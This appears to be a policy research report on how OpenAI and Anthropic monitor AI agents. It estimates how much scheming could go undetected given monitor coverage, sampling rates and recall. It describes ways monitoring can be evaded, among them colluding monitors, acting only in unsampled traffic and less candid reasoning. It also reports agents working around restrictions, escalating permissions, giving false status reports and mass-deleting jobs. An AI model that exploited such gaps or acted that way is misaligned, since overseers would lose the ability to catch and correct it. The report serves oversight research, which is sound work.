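OpenAI monitors its coding agents because it doesn't fully trust its models, but the monitor, GPT-5.4, is one of those models. If training has given these models a shared hidden goal, the monitor may deliberately not report an agent that pursues it.

This would be worse than ordinary poor recall because nobody would see it in the alerts. A monitor that colluded with schemers could still catch careless deletions and false status reports, so all its measured results would look good even though its recall for scheming had fallen to zero.

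The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought it made sense, on balance, to rely mainly on the most powerful models as monitors. OpenAI also checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. The main problem it saw was agents obsessed with completing the task, or seeming to complete it, and that obsession gives a monitor no particular reason to protect them.

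Extra monitors help to the extent that they catch acts the others miss. Two monitors with 50% recall each together catch 75% of acts if their failures are independent, and the number of acts that could have escaped falls from four to two. If they miss exactly the same acts, the second monitor adds nothing. Older OpenAI models probably fall between these two cases. They are less likely to share a goal that arose in the newest model's training, but they come from the same company and may have learned from similar data. They may also be too weak to follow what a stronger agent is doing.

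The argument from OpenAI's observations so far is less convincing, because most of them came through these monitors. If the monitors were protecting scheming agents by not flagging them, OpenAI would still have seen over-eager agents and no scheming. Employees' reports provide some independent evidence, but mostly about conspicuous behavior.

Collusion is still far from the most likely explanation for the lack of top-severity alerts. The agent and its monitor would have to share a goal, and the monitor would have to recognise when to withhold an alert, with no trace of either in the reasoning that the other monitors and OpenAI's staff can read. Collusion is worth testing for, and OpenAI said it planned evaluations to do so. A monitor from another developer would also help, since it would be less likely to share the agent's goal.

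### Traffic outside the 99.9%

The 99.9% was a percentage of internal coding traffic. It excluded customer use of OpenAI's models, as well as evaluation and training traffic. The exclusion mattered within months, because the Hugging Face incident occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff give agents a particular mix of tasks, and *How we measure alignment* warns that findings from internal use may not generalize to other deployments. An agent with a clean record of fixing OpenAI's code might behave differently in a customer's accounts department, or in a training run that rewards it for winning.

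Even for internal agents, coverage is lower under a broader definition. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an outside estimate from October 2026 that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. This estimate is compatible with the March figure because the dates and denominators differ. At 75% coverage and 50% recall, six acts could go undetected in a clean record instead of four, so recall would still be the larger unknown.

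### How OpenAI has extended its monitoring

OpenAI widened its monitoring in stages during 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated. OpenAI paused access to the model and added trajectory-level monitoring before restoring access to a limited group. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that coverage expanded again in August, during a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

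In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to customer traffic. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra says that the company added misalignment monitoring to all use of the model with tools in its external deployment, and that this takes significant computing power.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the whole monitoring system. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about the post, lists the workloads covered. For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most workloads of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

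The new system has layers, and a trajectory may not get the full reading that the March system gave it:

- Activation probes, which are cheap classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, screen much of the traffic.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent can open the full history if the reviewer flags something.
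- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and its most advanced training runs straight to the reviewer, without screening them with probes first. For other traffic, the reviewer sees what the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.

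This makes "monitored" more ambiguous than it was in March. The reviewer will probably see misbehavior of a kind the probes recognise, but only 5% of any other kind. If half of the acts that reach the reviewer are then detected, each act the probes miss has a 2.5% chance of detection, and a clean record is compatible with as many as 118 such acts even though OpenAI monitors all of the traffic. For these workloads, the stronger monitor's coverage is again a real limit on detection.

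The random sample provides evidence about what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real cases in that 5%, OpenAI can estimate that about 60 occurred in all the traffic the probes passed over. The estimate leaves out cases that the reviewer also fails to recognise, but the sample is still much better evidence than agreement with employees' reports.

OpenAI also handles flagged cases from customers' agents differently. NDTV Profit reports that these cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A customer may be well placed to judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but it sees only its own cases, so a pattern spread over many companies could be hard for any of them to recognise. If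 OpenAI later reports no confirmed scheming in customer traffic, readers will need to know who was able to review the flagged cases and confirm it.

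## Anthropic's internal agents: coverage from 100% down to 0.02%

Anthropic also monitors the AI agents its staff use, but it only samples much of their traffic. It checks one kind of internal traffic in full and only one call in 5,000 of another. Detecting no misbehavior is therefore useful evidence about some of Anthropic's internal use and very weak evidence about the rest.

### From one coding tool to most internal agents

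Anthropic has described this monitoring in a series of reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run for a possible future requirement. It concluded that the models deployed in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The monitoring it described covered Claude Code.

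On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6. It listed automatic monitoring of Claude Code, informal reports from staff, and checks on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Two weeks later, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework from Anthropic (2023), and committed to regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models.

The first Risk Report put coverage of internal Claude Code use at "a large majority". The vagueness of that phrase has a limited effect. At 50% recall, a clean record would leave room for eight undetected acts if "a large majority" meant 60%, and for four if it meant 95%. Traffic outside Claude Code was a much larger source of uncertainty.

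Anthropic published exact sampling rates in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used heavily as an autonomous agent. The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to The Next Web, Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The report raised the misalignment rating to "low", mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

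### Five sampling rates

Anthropic uses two monitors, both Claude models. One reads only completions, meaning what a model writes in a single call. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually contains the history of the task so far. That history can be very long, so reading only completions takes much less computing power. But an action that looks harmless by itself may not look harmless alongside the user's instructions.

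The table gives the August rates from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. Extended thinking is Anthropic's term for a model's chain of thought.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6, completion only | All |
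| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, completion only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic reported the same five sampling rates in April, when Claude Opus 4.6 served as both monitors. By the later report, the company had switched the second monitor to a newer model.

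"All" in the first row excludes some activity. In April, the monitors covered "most internal users", so some employees' agents were not covered by any of them. The first row also includes only completions that used extended thinking and came from common scaffolds.

The 25% figure understates how many tasks the second monitor sees. If an agent makes ten consequential tool calls and the monitor samples each at 25%, the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The monitor also reads everything that the completion-only monitor flags. Roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds eventually passes through the second monitor.

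The completion-only monitor depends heavily on the model's reasoning being honest, because it has little other evidence. Training can make the reasoning less honest. If a grader sees the reasoning and rewards some kinds over others, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic accidentally let graders see reasoning during training. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, gives leak rates of up to 5.1% for Mythos Preview in the training batches where leaks occurred. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing illicit behavior in tests where monitors could read its reasoning. The leaks may not be the cause, since it was also a more capable model, but reading every completion is less useful if the reasoning is less candid.

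### From a flag to a reviewer

In April, each monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, but scheming may be far rarer than that. If one exchange in a million contains a real attempt at sabotage, a monitor that reads a million exchanges will raise about 10,000 flags, of which at most one or two will be genuine.

A second stage therefore narrows the flags down by filtering out common kinds of false alarm, then using an AI tool to summarise the rest in several layers to bring out the most worrying actions. For the monitor that reads prompts, the filters discard 95% of flags, and about 30 transcript summaries a week reach a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers who specialise in controlling untrusted AI read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate some of them.

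If the monitors flagged a hypothetical 100,000 transcripts in a week and the filters discarded 95% of them, researchers would read 1% of the remaining 5,000, or 50 transcripts. They can't make up for a poor ranking, because the summariser's ranking determines which transcripts they see.

Anthropic ran one simple test of the second stage. Staff put five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day of real traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. That is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 34% at 95% confidence. If the monitor has 25% coverage and flags 90% of the acts it reads, and reviewers recognise every act they see, then as many as 15 acts could go undetected if the second stage keeps 80% of those flagged, and as many as 37 if it keeps 34%. Anthropic ran no comparable test of the second stage for the completion-only monitor.

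The pipeline has had mixed results on real cases. It surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's internal use, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But Mythos Preview also twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither got through the second stage. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on a few high-risk kinds of sabotage. Anthropic would still have liked the pipeline to surface the deletions, because they clearly went against what users wanted.

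### What a clean record leaves open

The monitors have found many instances of minor misbehavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the technical document that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, reports that working around restrictions and escalating subagents' permissions each appeared in fewer than one completion in 10,000. Clear dishonesty and unauthorized data transfers each appeared in fewer than two in a million. The monitors found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

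These rates can't safely be compared with OpenAI's, which look far higher. OpenAI found some kinds of deception among its agents' common faults, but it reviewed whole trajectories, each of which may contain hundreds of completions, while Anthropic counted single completions. The companies may also define dishonesty differently.

The count for scheming is zero, so the formula for undetected acts applies. The next table gives limits at 95% confidence for each sampling rate, assuming 50% recall. The middle column repeats the earlier limits for acts visible in only one call. The last column is for acts visible in ten separate calls, so sampling has ten chances to include one. Recall still applies once per act in that column, because a monitor that fails to recognize an act in one call will probably fail in the next.

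| Share of calls read | Undetected acts possible, one revealing call | Undetected acts possible, ten revealing calls |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 22 | 4 |
| 5% | 118 | 13 |
| 0.2% | about 3,000 | about 300 |
| 0.02% | about 30,000 | about 3,000 |

For acts that spread over many calls, 25% sampling is nearly as good as reading everything, which is a strong argument for Anthropic's approach to its main coding agents. A long project, such as building a hidden copy of a model, would leave traces in many calls, and the sampling would very likely pick up some of them. At the two lowest rates, zero detections would still be consistent with hundreds or thousands of acts, even if each act involved ten revealing calls.

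A single call can fall under more than one row of the table. A consequential tool call from a common scaffold, made with extended thinking, goes to the completion-only monitor every time and to the other monitor a quarter of the time. If the two monitors miss acts independently, the limit for such calls falls from four to three. Both monitors are Claude models, so they probably miss many of the same acts, which would make the benefit smaller.

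An overall limit on undetected scheming can't be lower than the limit for the least-monitored traffic in which the model could have schemed. Assuming perfect recall, the limit would be about 15,000 acts if all the scheming took place in traffic sampled at 0.02%. About half of agent text reportedly passes through the second monitor, but applying 50% coverage to all traffic, with the same assumption about recall, would wrongly put the limit at four.

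### Sampling by risk

It makes sense for Anthropic to read consequential tool calls much more often than ordinary traffic. A model that answers a question can mislead one person, who may check the answer, but a model that edits code or runs commands can do direct and possibly lasting damage. Most of the kinds of sabotage that Anthropic worries about, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting training data, require such actions.

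Suppose a company's agents make 1 million consequential calls and 100 million others, with 20 acts of sabotage in each group. The company can read 250,000 calls and recognizes any sabotage it reads. If it reads only consequential calls, it covers 25% of them and expects to catch five acts. If it spreads its reading evenly across all calls, it expects to catch about 0.1.

On these numbers, a company that wanted only to catch as many acts as possible would read every consequential call before reading anything else. Small samples of the other traffic are useful for checking whether the company has ranked the risks correctly. They can show that the ranking is badly wrong, but they will usually miss a moderate error. If the company reads 0.2% of the other 100 million calls, it has a 96% chance of finding nothing when those calls contain 20 acts and a 67% chance when they contain 200. Finding nothing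 becomes very unlikely only when the number of acts reaches the low thousands.

Anthropic would have to read about 6% of the traffic in the 0.2% row, thirty times as much as it does now, to bring that row's limit down to 100 acts, assuming 50% recall and one revealing call per act. Reading that much all the time may not be worth the cost. Raising the rate for a few weeks at a time would be cheaper and would still give a much better estimate for those weeks.

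These calculations assume random sampling, but some of the gaps in coverage aren't random. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its monitoring missed some agent use in ways that a sufficiently well-informed model could predict. It argued that this was more like a fixed loss of recall than an opening the model would exploit. When staff asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, the models did not mention these gaps, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would exploit them competently without being told of them.

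This is reasonable evidence about what Mythos Preview knew, although a model with something to hide might not have answered honestly. The evidence also has to be collected again for each new model. If a model knew where the coverage gaps were and acted only there, the detection probability would be zero and the table's limits would not apply.

### If a model acts more than once

The August report relies on the idea that Anthropic doesn't need to catch every harmful act if a misaligned model would keep trying. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument in four steps: a model that took harmful actions would probably make several attempts, many of them would fall in monitored traffic, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. The argument covers reversible harm from internal use and leaves out gradual sandbagging, which Anthropic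 considers harder to detect.

The third step of the argument works only if many of the attempts occur in well-covered traffic. With 50% recall and one revealing call per attempt, monitors that read 25% of the traffic have about a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. At 5% coverage the chance is 22%, and at 0.2% it is about 1%. Most internal agents run in common scaffolds, so a model that tends to misbehave throughout its work would plausibly make many of its attempts in well-covered traffic. This is less plausible if an unusual setup triggers the behavior.

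In April, Anthropic supported the first step with a calculation. Suppose a model has many good opportunities to cause harm and the same small, independent chance of acting on each, so that it acts once on average. It then has about a 37% chance of acting exactly once and about a 63% chance of either never acting or acting at least twice. Anthropic took the second figure as a reason to expect repeated attempts.

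But that 63% combines a chance of about 37% that a model never acts with a chance of about 26% that it acts two or more times, so more than half of it comes from models that never act. Among the models that act, 58% do so only once. Repeated attempts become likely only at a higher average. With an average of three, about 84% of the models that act do so more than once. Anthropic is right that a model would be unlikely to hit exactly the rate that makes a single act most probable, but a lower rate would make repetition even rarer among models that act.

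The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that dangerous misalignment would look distinct from the misbehavior that the company already detects and tolerates. If a monitor flagged an act of scheming, a reviewer might file it as an over-eager agent working around a restriction, and the count for scheming would stay at zero.

### The agent that deleted the jobs

One incident in the August report involved activity that no row of the sampling table covers. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use or include it in offline monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with a setting that skips permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover the subagents either. One subagent deleted a large number of jobs.

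Anthropic learned about these agents from the damage. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

A mistake is the most likely explanation. Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted jobs twice before, in cases the monitors did read, and mass deletion is a poor choice for a model trying to stay unnoticed. A transcript would probably have settled the question. If the agent's reasoning had listed jobs it wrongly believed were its own, for example, reviewers could have seen the error. Without a transcript, Anthropic can truthfully say it has no confirmed case of scheming here, but that would also be true if the agent had acted deliberately.

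The incident also shows why logging should be considered separately from reading. A company can go back to records it has not read after something goes wrong. In April, for example, Anthropic's offline monitoring of internal use did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, but the company logged all reinforcement learning trajectories and most evaluation trajectories. Staff could investigate them later, provided nobody had tampered with the logs. Keeping a record is also much cheaper than having a large model read it.

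If a subagent in the same position had changed a few experimental results, it would have left no obvious damage and no transcript. When agents are neither logged nor monitored, misbehavior is detected only if a person happens to notice it, so zero detections put no upper limit on the number of acts without obvious effects.

Anthropic's current blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks. But as of the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

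### Wider coverage and outside review

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, a mistake close to what happened in the deleted-jobs case.

The announcement gave no sampling rates for the newly covered traffic. It would be accurate whether the monitors read 25% of that traffic or 0.2%, so outsiders can't tell how much the change achieved unless the next report gives the rates.

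METR, the outside research organisation that later reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts, wrote an independent review of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). Anthropic released this review together with an internal one. According to the report, METR also received the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and commented on whether removing them was appropriate. Anthropic made some edits in response to the reviews. In 2026, outside testing of the monitoring found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

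This kind of access matters because the public reports withhold details of the monitoring's known gaps. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because future models could learn about the gaps from the internet or training data. But without these details, readers cannot judge whether the gaps are small and have to rely on a reviewer who has seen them.

Such review is not automatic, but since April 2026 the Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should next time. Anthropic does plan to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

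Sampling rates would be among the easier claims for a reviewer to check. For each kind of traffic, the reviewer would need the number of calls the agents made and the number the monitors read. The reviewer could take the first number from billing or server records instead of the monitoring system. Those records would also reveal activity that the monitoring system missed entirely, such as the subagents on the sensitive cluster, as long as the servers had counted their calls.

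## Abuse classifiers, and 133 million exchanges they did not check

Anthropic relies on abuse classifiers to catch requests for dangerous help in customer conversations. But for eleven months, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges between its models and paid contractors, and the lack of alerts looked the same as good behavior.

### From a request to an investigation

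Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a written "constitution" that describes which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains how the company revised the classifier for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Staff described benign uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

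When a classifier triggers, the system may refuse the request or give the user reduced service. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. A trigger should also leave a record for later review.

Some of those records lead to investigations. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes a case from May in which the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and Anthropic said similar research could lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. The proposed site was a military research institute, which made the request more suspicious.

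Investigators can also start from the users. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes Anthropic as saying it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Even conspicuous misuse can continue for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack further organizations. Anthropic eventually disrupted the activity, but recall can't be calculated from this case because nobody knows how many similar operations went unnoticed. The company also chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, so their number doesn't show how common misuse is.

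False alarms are easier to count than misses because users banned by mistake have a reason to complain, while people who obtained dangerous help have every reason to keep quiet. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 30 appeals.

### Which customer traffic the classifiers read

Coverage depends partly on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic had two tiers of protection, ASL-2 and ASL-3. That month's *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifiers among the protections for ASL-3 models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the protections for weaker ASL-2 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, as less extensive, and its summary of them lists training the model to refuse harmful requests and channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

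Coverage also depends on the user. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting them manually, and cybersecurity professionals can apply for permission to do work that the ordinary safeguards would block. Outside organizations test some unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has asked all those organizations to commit to best practices. These exceptions are sensible, because vaccine researchers and security testers need to discuss dangerous things. But they also mean the classifiers don't check some of the traffic where dangerous subjects are most common.

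Some filters apply only to certain products. For example, Anthropic checks uploads for child sexual abuse material on its "first-party services", which may not include every way customers reach Claude.

### What the company can still read later

A real-time classifier can block a conversation without storing it, but offline monitors and human investigators need a record. Under a zero-retention agreement, where the company does not store a customer's prompts and responses, a classifier can still inspect the text as it passes, but nobody can recheck that text later with a better classifier.

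Zero retention affects testing as well as commercial use. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says that outside evaluators use these settings when eligible, so that their tests aren't stored. This protects confidential test questions, but Anthropic then can't review the model's behavior in those tests if a new concern arises.

Anthropic has moved to a 30-day retention period for its most capable models. That is long enough for a search like the one for state-linked activity, but a monitoring fault can last much longer. A company that discovers an eleven-month gap but has only the last 30 days of records can reread about 9% of the affected period.

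Retention matters even more for misbehavior that nobody yet knows how to recognize. If researchers learn in October how to spot a new kind of scheming, a company that keeps records for 30 days can look for it in September's traffic but not in June's.

Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, allows the company to use flagged conversations to improve its models and detection even if the user has opted out of training. This helps Anthropic improve its classifiers more on cases like those they already catch than on cases they miss.

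### One setting, two failures

The gap was in Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with models and judge their answers. Anthropic first released models with the biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but according to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

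The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached human reviewers.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work.

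In March 2026, the alert log for these platforms was certain to be empty whatever the contractors asked, because the classifiers were off. It would also have been empty if the classifiers had checked every exchange and found nothing, so the empty log provides no evidence about misuse.

In this case, though, an empty log should have seemed strange, and anyone who knew that Anthropic's red-teamers were using the same platforms could have inferred that something was broken. Red-teamers deliberately try to obtain harmful answers, and a later scan flagged 1,135 transcripts from them and Anthropic's own teams as high risk. The original classifiers might have applied a different threshold, but it is hard to believe that they would have flagged none.

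That inference requires a separate count for each platform, because a combined log would have kept filling with alerts from other platforms. It also helps to record how many exchanges the classifier checked, since "no alerts" could otherwise mean that it checked 12 million exchanges and flagged none, or that it checked none at all. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping the logging independent of the switch that turns off blocking, and regularly feeding the filter a known violation to confirm that it responds.

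### What the later scan supports

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |
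| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Recall determines how far this rules out misuse. Here, recall means the chance that Sonnet 5 flags a real case and a reviewer recognizes it. The next table gives the largest number of cases that could have been missed, at 95% confidence, if staff had read every flagged transcript. The last column shows what Anthropic could have concluded with only the last 30 days of transcripts, assuming any misuse was spread evenly over the eleven months.

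| Recall | Cases possible with all transcripts | Cases possible with the last 30 days only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35 |
| 50% | 4 | 65 |
| 10% | 28 | about 330 |
| 1% | 298 | about 3,300 |

Recall was probably toward the high end, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon generally has to mention biology, and a capable model was screening for that one subject. If so, the scan is good evidence that ordinary contractors engaged in little or no serious misuse.

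Anthropic may be able to estimate recall from data it already has. Its red-teamers made harmful requests on the affected platforms, and the scan flagged 378 of their transcripts. If their records show that 420 transcripts contained such requests, the scan caught 90% of them, but if the total was 3,780, it caught only 10%. Red-teamers may write differently from real attackers, but this estimate would still be better than a guess.

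The evidence is weaker for the red-teamers. Staff read only 30 of their 378 flagged transcripts. Even if reviewers recognize every real case, finding none in a random 30 is consistent with up to 34 among the 378. Nearly all the transcripts were presumably genuine red-teaming. But Anthropic wrote that a red-teaming role would have given an attacker the access needed, and someone in that role could make harmful requests without seeming out of place. Reading the other 348 transcripts would take little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

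Anthropic said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since revised that report's rating from "very low" to "low". The scan covers only the gap that Anthropic found, so it can't reveal others.

### Why the classifiers say little about scheming

If the biology classifiers had checked all 133 million exchanges, Anthropic would know more about its contractors but hardly anything more about whether its models scheme. The later scan has the same limit because it covered what people typed, and evidence of scheming would mostly be in what the model wrote.

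Anthropic's internal monitors have quite different targets, which according to thezvi include deceiving the user, deliberately sabotaging the assigned task, weakening security and making an agent's activity harder to observe. A model could do any of these without mentioning a pathogen or writing malware. For example, if a customer asks for a summary of a drug trial and the model knowingly leaves out an unfavorable result, the request is harmless and the answer looks harmless too.

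An abuse classifier might still happen to catch some scheming. If a model wrote malware that nobody had asked for, a filter on its outputs could block it. But the filter could do this without detecting that the user had asked for something else, so an investigator might at first suspect the user.

Nobody has published a recall figure for abuse classifiers on covert misbehavior by a model, and for most kinds it may be close to zero. Suppose a company has inspected 20 million trajectories at 50% recall, which is equivalent to inspecting 10 million perfectly. It then adds a billion customer conversations that only abuse classifiers have checked. If the classifiers' recall for scheming is 0.01%, those conversations are equivalent to 100,000 perfectly inspected ones, and the evidence grows by 1%. Yet the company could now announce that it had seen no scheming in over a billion interactions, about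 fifty times as many as before.

The threat report, a product of this kind of inspection, covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse, all of which involve people misusing the model. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards, lower use or missed cases may explain that result. In any case, the result concerns attackers and is little evidence of whether those models have hidden goals.

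### Sabotage in customers' hands

Two of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic tracks involve a model sabotaging customers. The model could undermine research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government. In February, Anthropic expected both kinds of organization to use Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders used the model than about how its own staff used it.

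The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses less confidence about stopping harm in these settings. It rates catastrophic harm from external use as less likely than harm from internal use, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it begins. It describes most reversible harm from internal use as "likely to be mitigated". The report's detailed appendix on monitoring covers internal use.

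Anthropic relies partly on people outside the company to report problems. Users can report safety issues by email, and researchers can use its vulnerability and bug-bounty programs. Like any user reports, these would do little to expose a model that gave a ministry slightly slanted advice.

Aggregated analysis doesn't fill this gap either. Anthropic's 2026 pilot, which let outside researchers study usage patterns, excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers, who probably include most governments and rival developers.

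As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents. In September 2026, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to customers' tool use, which shows that a company can look for a model's own misbehavior in external traffic, at least where it can read that traffic. If a contract prevents the company from reading it, the customer could run a similar monitor on its own records and report how many trajectories it checked and anything it found.

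## Privacy-preserving usage analysis: Clio and Anthropic Insights

Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations in bulk, is good at revealing widespread behavior, but it is likely to miss a single act of scheming no matter how many conversations it processes.

### How Clio works

In the 2024 paper that introduced Clio, Anthropic describes research runs that work roughly as follows:

1. Staff draw a random sample of conversations. They can narrow it by having a Claude model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns US politics.
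2. The system records attributes of each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary software can count the turns, but a Claude model has to write the short summary of what the user asked for.
3. Another model converts each summary into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups summaries with similar numbers.
4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
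5. A Claude model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each remaining group, plus 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and description. A further check removes descriptions that contain private information.
6. Analysts browse the surviving groups in a hierarchy.

Each step removes detail. In one example from a public dataset, a person asks how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. At the top of the hierarchy, that conversation is grouped under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

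The loss of detail protects users. An automated check of 5,000 conversations found private information in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

For its main study of usage, Anthropic ran Clio on one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, all from the Free and Pro versions of its Claude.ai chat service. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%.

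### What the accuracy tests measured

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations covering 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Anthropic attributes part of that drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

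Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. A summary of a long agent task could likewise leave out the one improper thing the agent did.

These are good results for measuring common topics, but they provide almost no evidence about rare events. If two of the 19,476 conversations had contained scheming and Clio had misfiled both, its accuracy would have fallen by about 0.01 percentage points. The tests also concerned topics, and Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it did not validate questions about the model's behavior. It adds that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support answers to them.

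### What Clio found for safety teams

When safety teams use Clio, they turn off the minimum group size, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to accounts and read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules.

Several findings depended on looking at many conversations together. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic says no single conversation broke its rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed the accounts. Clio also revealed a network that used one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

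Staff also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's abuse classifiers. A Claude model rated each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Staff then compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

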